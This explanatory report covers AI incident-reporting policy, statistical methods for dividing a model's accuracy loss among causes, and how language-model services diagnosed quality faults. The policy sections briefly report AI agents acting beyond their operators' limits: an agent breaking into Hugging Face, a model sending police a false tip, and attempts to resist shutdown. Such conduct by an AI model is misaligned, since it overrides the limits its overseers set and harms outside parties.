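Federal guidance from the same month uses a broader definition. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency define a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits set by its operator. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, because those have a different cause and need a different fix.

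The guidance is voluntary. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has separately told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, in October, it put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

A reporting deadline also does little until someone notices the incident. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard about the error in early October. Even if California's law had covered the tip, its 15-day limit would have started only at discovery, so the company could have met it. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before the company knew. A law could shorten the time before discovery only by requiring better monitoring, as Article 72 does in general terms.

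### Proposals in the US Congress

In June 2024, Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub to Congress through the Federation of American Scientists. They wanted NIST to run it, at an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. Some accounts in May 2026 said Congress was considering the hub, but the closest bill is H.R. 9333, which would have NIST set up a voluntary national database of AI flaws, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative.

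Other bills would make reporting compulsory. The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would give developers of designated models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce. Such activity includes theft of model weights and attempts to resist shutdown, even if no one is hurt, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

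The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not cover that break-in, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

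H.R. 9917 was still in committee on 26 November 2026. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

### What the reports ask for

The table compares what each kind of report has to contain. New York's list is nearly the same as California's. The European column shows only what Article 73 itself requires, because the Act leaves the details to guidance from the European Commission.

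| Item | AI Incident Database | NASA's form for pilots | California, SB 53 | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Only if the article gives it | Type of aircraft | No | Not specified |
| Conditions | Only if the article gives them | Yes, such as weather and light | Only whether the developer was using the model internally | Not specified |
| Time in use | No | The pilot's flying hours, not the aircraft's | No | Not specified |
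| Exposure | No | No | No | Not specified |
| Suspected cause | Only if the article gives it | Yes, in the reporter's own words | No | Link between the system and the harm, followed by an investigation |
| Proof of the fix | No | No | No | Corrective action, but no proof that it worked |

California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Such a report shows an official that something serious has happened, but an official with ten of them would struggle to work out whether the same faulty version caused all ten incidents. The federal guidance on control incidents is closer to the military procedure FRACAS. It calls on developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart the system.

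The person reporting need not supply all of the missing items. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, from a NIST workshop in May 2026, Turri (2026) suggested linking incident reports to public registries of AI systems, which record a system's purpose, its techniques and who is responsible for it. If developers also kept each entry's version history current, investigators could look up what had changed before a failure. Exposure, or how much a system is used, would need a separate regular report, like the monthly mileage that companies testing automated vehicles file in California. For a chatbot, this might be the number of conversations with each version.

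### Mandatory, voluntary or mixed reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that voluntary reporting misses the companies that most need watching. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the most responsible companies get blamed for harm done by the least responsible ones.

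Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replies that sweeping mandates burden developers and may yield little useful information. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Medical device reports partly support his view, because many lack basic details such as the date even though manufacturers are required to file them. But the missing details are also a reason to improve the form, and a narrow mandate would leave out the frequent small failures from which analysts could learn the most about causes.

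Voluntary reporting should produce more candid reports. A company has reason to write as little as the law allows when it reports to an agency that can fine it. Croxton and colleagues therefore chose NIST, which sets standards but doesn't enforce them, to receive the reports. They also want the form to have few compulsory fields, and companies that contribute to get early access to the collected data.

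Aviation is a weak precedent for AI incident reporting. Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA agrees in return not to take away their licences. An AI developer whose model fails has usually broken no rule, so the government has few penalties to waive. Anonymity is also harder to provide. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, and an account of an unusual failure may identify one of them. Aviation-style reporting might suit individual engineers better than companies. Turri proposes an anonymous channel for engineers, and Croxton and colleagues would add legal protection against retaliation.

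The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, would make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reports of near-misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Dixon and Frase would add a third channel for the public. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and airliners that shows the value of several sources. It estimated that 91% of collisions were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added details to another 7%.

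If companies must report serious incidents but can choose whether to report near-misses, a company can avoid reporting a serious incident by classifying it as a near-miss. A regulator could reduce this problem by inspecting a random sample of the incidents a company didn't report. Analysts also can't add mandatory and voluntary reports together, because companies file them for different reasons.

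Lawsuits complicate all three options. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and when could be as useful to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Thierer raises the same risk. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society answers that a company that took part in safety monitoring and made improvements can show a court that it acted reasonably. That defense would help only companies that fixed faults promptly, since reporting a fault and then leaving it unfixed would create evidence of negligence.

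Wei and Heim found that systems meant for both learning and punishment are rare in the nine industries they studied, because the two aims need opposite designs. They suggest separate systems, such as one for companies to share information and another where citizens' complaints can lead to audits. A system shared among companies could restrict access to identifying details, as the oil industry's OREDA database does, instead of destroying them, as NASA does.

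## Methods for dividing a loss of accuracy among its causes, 2021 to 2026

The imaginary delivery robots' detector missed 3.6% of obstacles at launch and 9.5% a year later. Suppose that the reviewers go back to drawing video at random and still find 9.5%, so the rise doesn't come from how they choose it. They then sort the obstacles by time of day:

| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of obstacles met at night | 20% | 50% |
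| Miss rate by day | 2% | 3% |
| Miss rate at night | 10% | 16% |
| Overall miss rate | 3.6% | 9.5% |

The robots now do more of their work at night, when the detector has always done worse, and the detector misses more obstacles than it used to, both by day and at night. Together these two changes added 5.9 points, and the company wants to know how much each contributed.

### Two orders, two answers

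If only the share of night work had changed, the robots would have missed 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.0% of obstacles. By this calculation, night work added 2.4 points and the higher miss rates added the other 3.5. But the company could just as well change the miss rates first. Today's miss rates with the launch mix of day and night work give 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 16% = 5.6%. In this order, the miss rates account for 2.0 points and night work for 3.9.

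Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because each change increases the effect of the other. The miss rate at launch was 8 points higher at night than by day, and a year later the gap was 13 points. Moving 30% of the work into the night therefore raises the overall miss rate by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points under the old rates and by 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 points under the new ones. The difference of 1.5 points exists only because both changes happened.

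Economists have a similar problem with pay gaps between groups. Since 1973 they have split each gap into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) note this precedent in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*.

One way to avoid choosing an order is the *Shapley value*, which comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a team's winnings among its players. It is a cause's average contribution over all possible orders:

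φ(j) = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of causes that come before cause j in the order, and v(S) is the rise in the miss rate if only the causes in S had changed. The share for night work is (2.4 + 3.9) / 2 = 3.15 points, and the share for the higher miss rates is (3.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.75 points. The shares always add up to the total rise, which is 5.9 points in this example, and a cause that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. Ten causes can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, but there are only 1,024 combinations to evaluate. For longer lists, analysts usually approximate the shares.

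The rule gives each cause half of the 1.5 points they produced jointly. This equal split is a convention and isn't based on anything about the robots. Shapley values also don't predict what a repair would achieve. If the company cut night work back to 20% today, the miss rate would fall by 3.9 points. If it restored the old miss rates instead, the rate would fall by 3.5 points. These figures add up to more than the whole rise because either repair removes the joint part. A manager deciding what to fix first needs them more than the Shapley values.

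Some methods fix the order in which they consider causes. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns credit-risk models, tests for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining gap to degradation of the model itself. If the robot company used this approach, it would attribute 2.4 points to night work and the remaining 3.5 to the detector, even if the detector was fine and scratched lenses had caused the remaining loss.

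### What the higher miss rates could hide

"Higher miss rates" describes part of the loss without explaining it. Scratches on the lenses could have raised the miss rate by one point in daylight and by six at night. Or the lenses could be perfect and the obstacles harder. Say that rental scooters now make up 10% of all obstacles, and that the detector misses 12% of them by day and 70% in the dark. If it handles everything else as it did at launch, its miss rates are

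- by day, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%
- at night, 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16%

This fits the reviewers' table exactly. So does the story about scratches, and so would many combinations of the two.

The division also depends on what the reviewers record. If they recorded the kind of obstacle, and scooters were the cause, they would find the same miss rates as before for every familiar kind. The 2.75 points would then look like another change in mix. They still couldn't confirm that the detector had always been bad at scooters, because there were none in the launch video.

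### Replacing one mechanism at a time

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, applied the Shapley value to changes in data. Their method starts from a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph allows an analyst to write the joint distribution of all the variables as a product:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

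Each factor is a *mechanism*, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. The method assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

Suppose the robots' pictures have become darker. A minimal graph has one arrow, from the hour of work to the brightness of the picture. On a scale from 0 to 100, average brightness at launch was 80 by day and 20 at night, and dirt on the lenses has since lowered both by 4. The analyst proceeds as follows:

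1. Estimate each mechanism from the old data and again from the new.
2. Test which mechanisms changed. To test brightness, the analyst labels every picture "old" or "new" and checks whether the label still helps to predict brightness once the hour is known. If it doesn't, the analyst treats the mechanism as unchanged and estimates it from both periods together. Without this step, random differences between two samples would earn an unchanged mechanism a share of the blame.
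3. Replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, one after another, and record how average brightness changes each time.
4. Repeat for every order and average the results.

Average brightness fell from 68 to 46. The new working hours account for 18 points of the fall and the dirt for 4. These figures are the same whichever cause is counted first, because the dirt darkens pictures by the same amount at all hours.

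The method needs no labels because it explains why data changed, not why a model got worse. It does need the causal graph and, in practice, overlap between the periods. For example, if no robot worked at 3 a.m. in the launch month, the old data can't show how bright a picture from a clean lens would be at that hour.

Budhathoki and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with two to five variables and known changes of 1 to 5 units. With 500 records and a regression formula of the right form, the errors summed across all variables averaged 0.29. A more flexible model, which had to learn the form of the relations, gave less accurate results, and its errors grew with the size of the change.

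The researchers then compared two groups instead of two periods, using 30,718 records from the 1994 US census to ask why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation and income, and occupation affects income. The method attributed nearly all of the difference to the mechanism that leads from education to occupation, meaning that men and women with the same level of education had different jobs. The researchers suspect this is partly because the men and women had studied different subjects, which were not recorded in the census data. If they had been, some of the difference might have moved from occupation to education, as the robots' loss moves when reviewers record the kind of obstacle.

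The main weakness of these methods is that they depend on a causal graph. The same data often fit several graphs, and if analysts can't tell which one is right, they can't determine each cause's share of the loss either. A changed mechanism may also mean that the graph is missing a cause. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of users whose activity changes although their demographics do not, which points to a hidden factor.

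### From changed data to lost accuracy

The size of a change in the data is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the idea of replacing mechanisms but measures how each replacement changes the model's average error.

To do this they need the model's error in situations that never occurred. The robot company has data from launch, when nothing had changed, and from today, when everything has. It has no data from a world in which only night work increased. Zhang and colleagues simulate that world with *importance weighting*, which gives each old case more or less weight according to how much more or less common such cases have become. Night obstacles rose from 20% to 50% of the total, so each one from launch counts 2.5 times. Day obstacles fell from 80% to 50%, so each counts 0.625 times. The weighted miss rate is

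0.2 × 2.5 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 2% = 6.0%

which is the figure from the first calculation, now obtained from individual launch records.

Counting shares becomes impossible with dozens of variables, so the researchers pool old and new records and train a classifier to tell them apart. In a pool with equal numbers of each, a good classifier would give a night obstacle a 71% chance of being new, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. The weight is the odds, 71 to 29, or about 2.5. For a mechanism such as brightness given the hour, they train one classifier on the hour alone and another on both the hour and brightness, then divide the second one's odds by the first one's. If several mechanisms change at once, they multiply the weights. Once they have an error estimate for every combination, they calculate the Shapley values as before.

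The method requires a known causal graph, observations of every variable in it, and correct answers for both old and new cases. Every kind of case that occurs now must also have occurred before. If no launch picture had fog, for example, reweighting the launch pictures cannot make up for its absence. If fog appeared in one launch picture in 1,000 and now appears in one in ten, each foggy launch picture counts 100 times, so a handful of pictures determines the result.

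The graph matters because the same loss of accuracy can have different causes. For example, a model might predict Y as half of X. In one case, Y equals X plus noise, and the average X rises from 0 to 2. In another, X equals Y plus noise, and the average Y rises from 0 to 2. The model's mean squared error rises by 1 in both cases. The cause is the change in X in the first case and the change in Y in the second, and only the direction of the arrow between X and Y distinguishes them.

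In the paper's main case study, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it at four in the South, with only 250 southern patients. They deliberately removed many older patients from the Midwestern data so that they would know one cause of the loss. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 (29.5%) of this increase to age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients and trained a new model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 southern patients, either alone or combined with the Midwestern data.

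The method found a cause the researchers had planted, and the repair it suggested helped. Nobody knows the true shares of the other 70%, so the study can't show whether the method got them right. In simulations where the answer was known, it did well with the correct graph, but with the arrow reversed, it divided the blame between two mechanisms although only one had changed.

Zhang and colleagues also studied tumour recognition in microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. They attributed most of the loss of accuracy between hospitals to differences in the images, and little to differences in the relation between image and diagnosis. Images can differ because the patients or the scanners differ, and this two-part split can't distinguish those causes.

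### Comparing only where both periods have data

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do without a causal graph. They divide the loss between a change in the inputs, X, and a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, Y given X. The second change can be measured only on inputs that occur in both periods, so they construct a *shared distribution* that favours inputs common to both:

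s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are how often input x occurs in the old and new data. For the robots, with time of day as the only input, this gives 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.14 for night and 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.31 for day. Scaled to add up to 1, the shared distribution is 32% night. The loss then divides into three steps:

| Step | Miss rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| From the launch mix to the shared mix, at launch rates | 3.6% → 4.5% | +0.9 |
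| From launch rates to today's rates, in the shared mix | 4.5% → 7.1% | +2.6 |
| From the shared mix to today's mix, at today's rates | 7.1% → 9.5% | +2.4 |

Night work gets 3.3 points in total and the higher miss rates get 2.6. The Shapley values were 3.15 and 2.75, so two reasonable rules divide the loss slightly differently using the same four numbers.

The first step is large if familiar but difficult cases have become more common. The third is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training. If the reviewers recorded the kind of obstacle, the scooters would fall outside the shared distribution, and the misses on them would count toward the third step. Cai and colleagues' method can therefore handle new kinds of case that importance weighting from the old data alone could not. Its weights are also steadier, because it weights each old case by a classifier's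 estimate of the probability that the case is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. No weight can then exceed one when the two samples are the same size.

The main test used census data. A model trained to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job was about 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The change in the relation between the inputs and employment accounted for 6.3 points of the loss, with a standard error of about one point, and the two changes in the inputs accounted for 0.8 and 1.4. The researchers had caused the change in the relation by leaving education out of the data. Marylanders are better educated on average, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers put education back and trained a new model on West Virginia, it was 70% accurate in Maryland. People with the same education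 may have had much the same job prospects in both states, with the apparent difference coming from the missing column.

In two further tests, the researchers changed the mix of ages in the training data. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, nearly all of the 17-point loss in the general population fell into the third step, and collecting data on older people helped. When the data included older people but over-represented the young, the first step accounted for 2.0 points and the third for 5.2. The researchers' own guide recommends collecting new data when the third step is large, but reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The steps can therefore be used to find repairs to try, but not to choose reliably between them.

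The division can also change when only the model does. On satellite images, the researchers compared ordinary training with a method called DANN, which teaches a network to describe old and new images in ways that are hard to tell apart. They applied the decomposition to these descriptions:

| Training method | Change in the descriptions | Change in the relation between description and answer |
|---|---|---|
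| Ordinary | 7.4 points | 0.0 points |
| DANN | 1.7 points | 5.3 points |

DANN did not improve accuracy on new images. It made the model's representations of old and new images more alike, but this moved the loss from one cause to the other in the breakdown, even though the data had changed in the same way for both models.

The approach needs labels from both periods and at least some inputs in common. It works only for measures that average over individual cases, such as the miss rate, so it can't be used for the F1 score. Its broadest limitation is that a change in the relation can have many sources. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error (for the robots, scratches), in people's behaviour (pedestrians who have learned to step in front of the robots) and in unrecorded factors (scooters).

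Feng and colleagues argue that the two-part split is too coarse to show which repair is needed. A hospital whose readmission model does badly might find that a few diagnoses now appear more often in its records. If the patients are sicker, the hospital should retrain the model, but if staff have changed how they record diagnoses, it should review those changes. Feng and colleagues try to identify the variables responsible without a full causal graph, by testing how well a hypothetical change in a few variables explains the pattern of losses across patients.

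An average can also hide a large loss of accuracy in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. If the whole difference fell on a tenth of the patients, the model's accuracy for them would be 20 points lower. The paper's method first tests whether accuracy has fallen sharply for any sizeable group, and then whether a change in a few variables could explain the fall. It keeps every explanation that the data do not rule out, so a small dataset may leave many. An expert still has to find the true cause among them.

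### Changes in the population and faults in the records

Leest and colleagues built their 2026 method to separate changes in the population from faults in the recording, which can look alike in the data. In their music streaming example, they simulated a real fall in listening, a failed join that only made listeners look inactive, and both together. These are the average errors of three simple ways to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels:

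| What had happened | Assume nothing changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that only the population changed. *Optimal transport* assumes that the listeners stayed the same and only the recording of their activity changed, so it matches each new record with a similar old one and uses the old one's label. Each method gave a good estimate when its assumption was true, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was false, including when both the population and the recording had changed.

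Leest and colleagues instead reproduce both kinds of change on old data with known labels. The steps are:

1. Use the system's own logs to find out which recording steps have changed. The logs may show, for instance, that a join now fails more often, that a table is a week old or that a new software version is converting currencies.
2. Damage the old records in the same way. If age is now missing from 60% of records, delete it from 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the live system does.
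3. Reweight the old records to match today's population, using only variables that the faults have not touched.
4. Run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the known labels.
5. To estimate what a repair would gain, undo one fault in the damaged data and score the model again.

For the robots, this might mean adding artificial scratches to the launch video and giving the night scenes more weight. The company should use the robots' clocks to work out the share of night scenes, rather than the brightness of the pictures, which the scratches may affect. The paper's tests used only tables of data, so it is unclear how well the idea would work with video.

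The last step measures the gain from reversing one change while everything else stays as it is today, as the robots' 3.5 points did. These gains needn't add up to the total loss, but an operator can use them directly to rank repairs.

The researchers tested the combined method on twelve public datasets with changes in population, and on three more that followed streaming subscribers, taxi trips and loans over time. They planted missing values, outdated values and wrong conversions in the data. With missing values in the twelve datasets, the method's average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting, 0.048 for assuming that nothing had changed and 0.122 for optimal transport. The combined method did best in most comparisons, but for loans with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score.

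Adjusting for the population made the estimated gain from a repair more accurate in every combination of data, fault and measure that the paper reports. In the ninth week of its streaming example, amounts of money were recorded in the wrong units. Correcting the units would have helped more than any other repair. The method ranked this repair first but underestimated its benefit, whereas a test that reproduced the fault on the old population predicted that the repair would do slight harm.

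These tests were easier than real deployments because the researchers had planted the faults and specified them in the method's input. When they planted four faults and disclosed only some, the estimates were worse, but still better than those from importance weighting, even with only one fault disclosed. The researchers did not test what happens if an operator blames the wrong fault. Step 3 can also miss a change in the population that doesn't show up in the undamaged variables, which may be why the method did not detect the unexplained drop in performance in week 8.

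### Experiments on the system itself

Where two explanations fit the same records, the company can change something and see what happens. The four most useful experiments hold different things constant:

| Experiment | What stays the same | What a difference can be due to |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the launch video through today's software | Streets, lenses, correct answers | The software and model, but only the parts that the video passes through |
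| Fit new lenses to robots chosen at random | Streets, dates, software | The lenses, and anything else that fitting them changes |
| Run the old and new versions at the same time, on robots chosen at random | Streets, dates, typical wear | The version, including how it makes the robots behave |
| Return the whole fleet to the old version | Robots and usual routes | The version, if nothing else changed in the same weeks |

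Replaying the launch video is the cheapest method and puts nobody at risk. The video shows the streets as they were at launch, filmed through clean lenses, so if today's software still misses 2% of the obstacles by day and 10% at night, the detector has not become worse under launch conditions. But the company has to check where the video enters the system. If the update compresses pictures too heavily before they reach the detector, and the company feeds in the stored video after that step, the replay will not reveal the fault.

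Fitting new lenses to some robots shows how the hardware affects the miss rate on today's streets, which the weekly photographs of a test card do not. Suppose robots with new lenses miss 12% of obstacles at night while the others still miss 16%. With 2,000 night obstacles in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error would be larger if the robots kept passing the same few posts. A mechanic who fits a lens may also straighten the camera, so the company could have the old lens removed and refitted on a third group. If those robots improve as much, the new glass did not cause the improvement.

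Running two versions side by side shows effects that replay can't, such as whether the new software makes robots turn later and meet obstacles at worse angles. The company could easily have made this comparison with a *canary release*, in which a developer first gives a new version to a small part of the fleet.

How two versions of a model compare depends on the cases they are given. A retrained model may do better on new patients and worse on those the old model handled well. *TRACE* (2026) scores both models on the original population and relates the difference to unstable retraining, the distance between old and new data, and ordinary errors of generalisation. Its warning score closely tracked the actual loss in tests on artificial data and images.

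Engineers often roll back first because it may fix the problem immediately. But rolling back is a weaker test because it compares one month with another. If the company rolls back in spring and longer days cut the night share from 50% to 40%, the miss rate will fall from 9.5% to 8.2% even if the old version is no better. Rolling back one depot at a time, in random order, would guard against this because depots still on the new version have the same longer days.

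Restoring an earlier state can also worsen a model's performance. In week 12 of the streaming example, restoring up-to-date activity data would have lowered the model's F1 score because the model would have missed more of the subscribers who left, even though it would have raised fewer false alarms.

If the replay rules out the software as a cause, and new lenses reduce the miss rates to 2.2% by day and 12% at night, fitting them to every robot would lower the overall rate from 9.5% to 7.1%. At launch, when 20% of the work was at night, the same lenses would have lowered the overall rate by only 1.4 points instead of 2.4. The day and night miss rates would still be slightly higher than at launch. The reviewers could check whether scooters explain the remaining difference by comparing the miss rate for familiar obstacles at launch with the rate on robots that have new lenses.

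## Complaints, logs and incident reviews at language-model services, 2023 to 2026

By the late 1990s, Microsoft's software ran on tens of millions of computers, and the company's programmers could no longer examine crash reports one at a time. In 1999 Microsoft began to collect and sort them automatically with a system called Windows Error Reporting. Companies that run chatbots and other language-model services have as many users, but they can't simply copy the system, because a bad answer doesn't cause a crash that would trigger a report.

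### How Microsoft sorted crashes

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes an *error*, which is a single event, from a *bug*, the fault in the code that causes one or more errors. When a program crashes, Windows makes a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the position of the instruction that was running. Reports that probably come from the same bug go into one *bucket*. Microsoft's servers then refine the sorting with about 500 more rules. Under one rule, they never attribute a crash to the basic functions that copy memory, because the mistake is in the code that called them.

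Most reports only add one to a bucket's count. If programmers need more detail about a bucket, the system collects some of the contents of memory from the next computers that report that error. Most users therefore send very little data.

If reports of one bug are sorted into several buckets, a serious problem looks like a few minor ones. If reports of two bugs share a bucket, programmers may fix one bug and think they are done until they see that reports of the other are still arriving.

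Programmers start with the largest buckets. The team's early motto, "data not decibels", meant fixing the bugs that affected the most users before those that drew the loudest complaints. In a trial of Office 2010, the top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of reports, according to the later journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. But the number of reports can differ greatly from the number of people affected. During a malware outbreak in 2007, one computer sent 27,000 reports.

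A large collection of reports can also reveal causes that no single report would. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes in a part of Windows that records system events. Of the affected computers, 96% had one company's device driver, which was much less common in reports of other errors. The driver turned out to be corrupting memory that Windows used later. The other reports served as a comparison group, so Microsoft didn't need to know how long anyone had used the driver.

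In data from seven Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug if an automatic system reported it than if a person did. According to the journal version of the study, automatic reports record the program's internal state, while people describe what they saw on the screen.

Language-model services depend mostly on reports from users, because a wrong answer leaves no failed instruction that could be used to label it. Users can press a thumbs-down button or complain online, but participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Models' output is also partly random, so a worse answer than yesterday's may be due to chance.

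### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In 2023 many users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, published a test comparing the model's March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. The March version answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4%.

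But all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also tested the models on numbers that were not prime. They concluded that the models were mostly guessing, and that the March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed, but nobody had shown that it had lost an ability.

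Chen and his co-authors then revised their test so that half of the numbers were not prime. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. The June score is what a model would get by nearly always answering "not prime", as Narayanan and Kapoor had said. The March score is too high for guessing alone. The revised paper attributes part of the drop to the June version less often following the instruction to think step by step. The June version may still have been able to solve the problems if made to work through them.

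A change in behaviour can be a failure even if the model's abilities are intact. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the marks, but software that ran the answers directly would have failed on most of them.

Both versions received the same questions, so a change in what users were asking couldn't explain the differences in their answers. The comparison couldn't show what OpenAI had changed between March and June, which only the company knew.

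### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

In September 2025 a developer gave a detailed account from the inside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a month of complaints about the company's Claude models to three faults in the systems that run them:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | Fix from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
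| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Old settings restored on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Old code restored between 4 and 12 September |

The review gives two dates for the start of the compiler bug, while *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status log, gives 26 August.

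The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The review doesn't give these percentages for the other two faults.

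The third fault began with a repair. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one from the likelier ones. On Google's AI chips, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. If a model gave "Paris" a 95% chance of coming next and "Paris" disappeared, the model had to choose from the tokens that shared the other 5%.

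Anthropic's engineers had noticed a form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they installed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. That bug made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but restored the old code there as a precaution.

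### Why the reports conflicted and the tests missed the faults

Users' reports contradicted one another because the faults had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms. The first fault also affected some users more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too.

Suppose each user sends 50 requests, in two conversations of 25. If 0.8% of requests went wrong at random, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer, and usually only one. If 0.8% of whole conversations went wrong instead, fewer than 2% of users would be affected, but they would get 25 bad answers in a row. Those users could accurately complain of a wasted afternoon even if nearly everyone else accurately reported no change.

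Customers can also use Claude through Amazon and Google, and the differences between platforms were a useful clue. The first fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither. If the models themselves had got worse, users of all three services should have noticed. An analyst would have needed to know which service each complainer used to see this pattern in the complaints.

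Anthropic had run its usual tests and released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because test scores vary so much by chance. If a model normally gets 70% right on a 500-question test, the standard error is about two points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of those fail, the score drops by only 0.56 points. Detecting that drop reliably would take more than 50,000 questions before the fault and as many after it. In the worst hour the drop would have been 11 points, enough for the 500-question test to detect, but only if its questions had passed through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

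Anthropic's privacy rules slowed diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers could therefore examine some of the complaints but had little access to ordinary conversations for comparison. Microsoft had identified the faulty driver by making that kind of comparison. Anthropic plans to build tools for investigating feedback without weakening these privacy protections.

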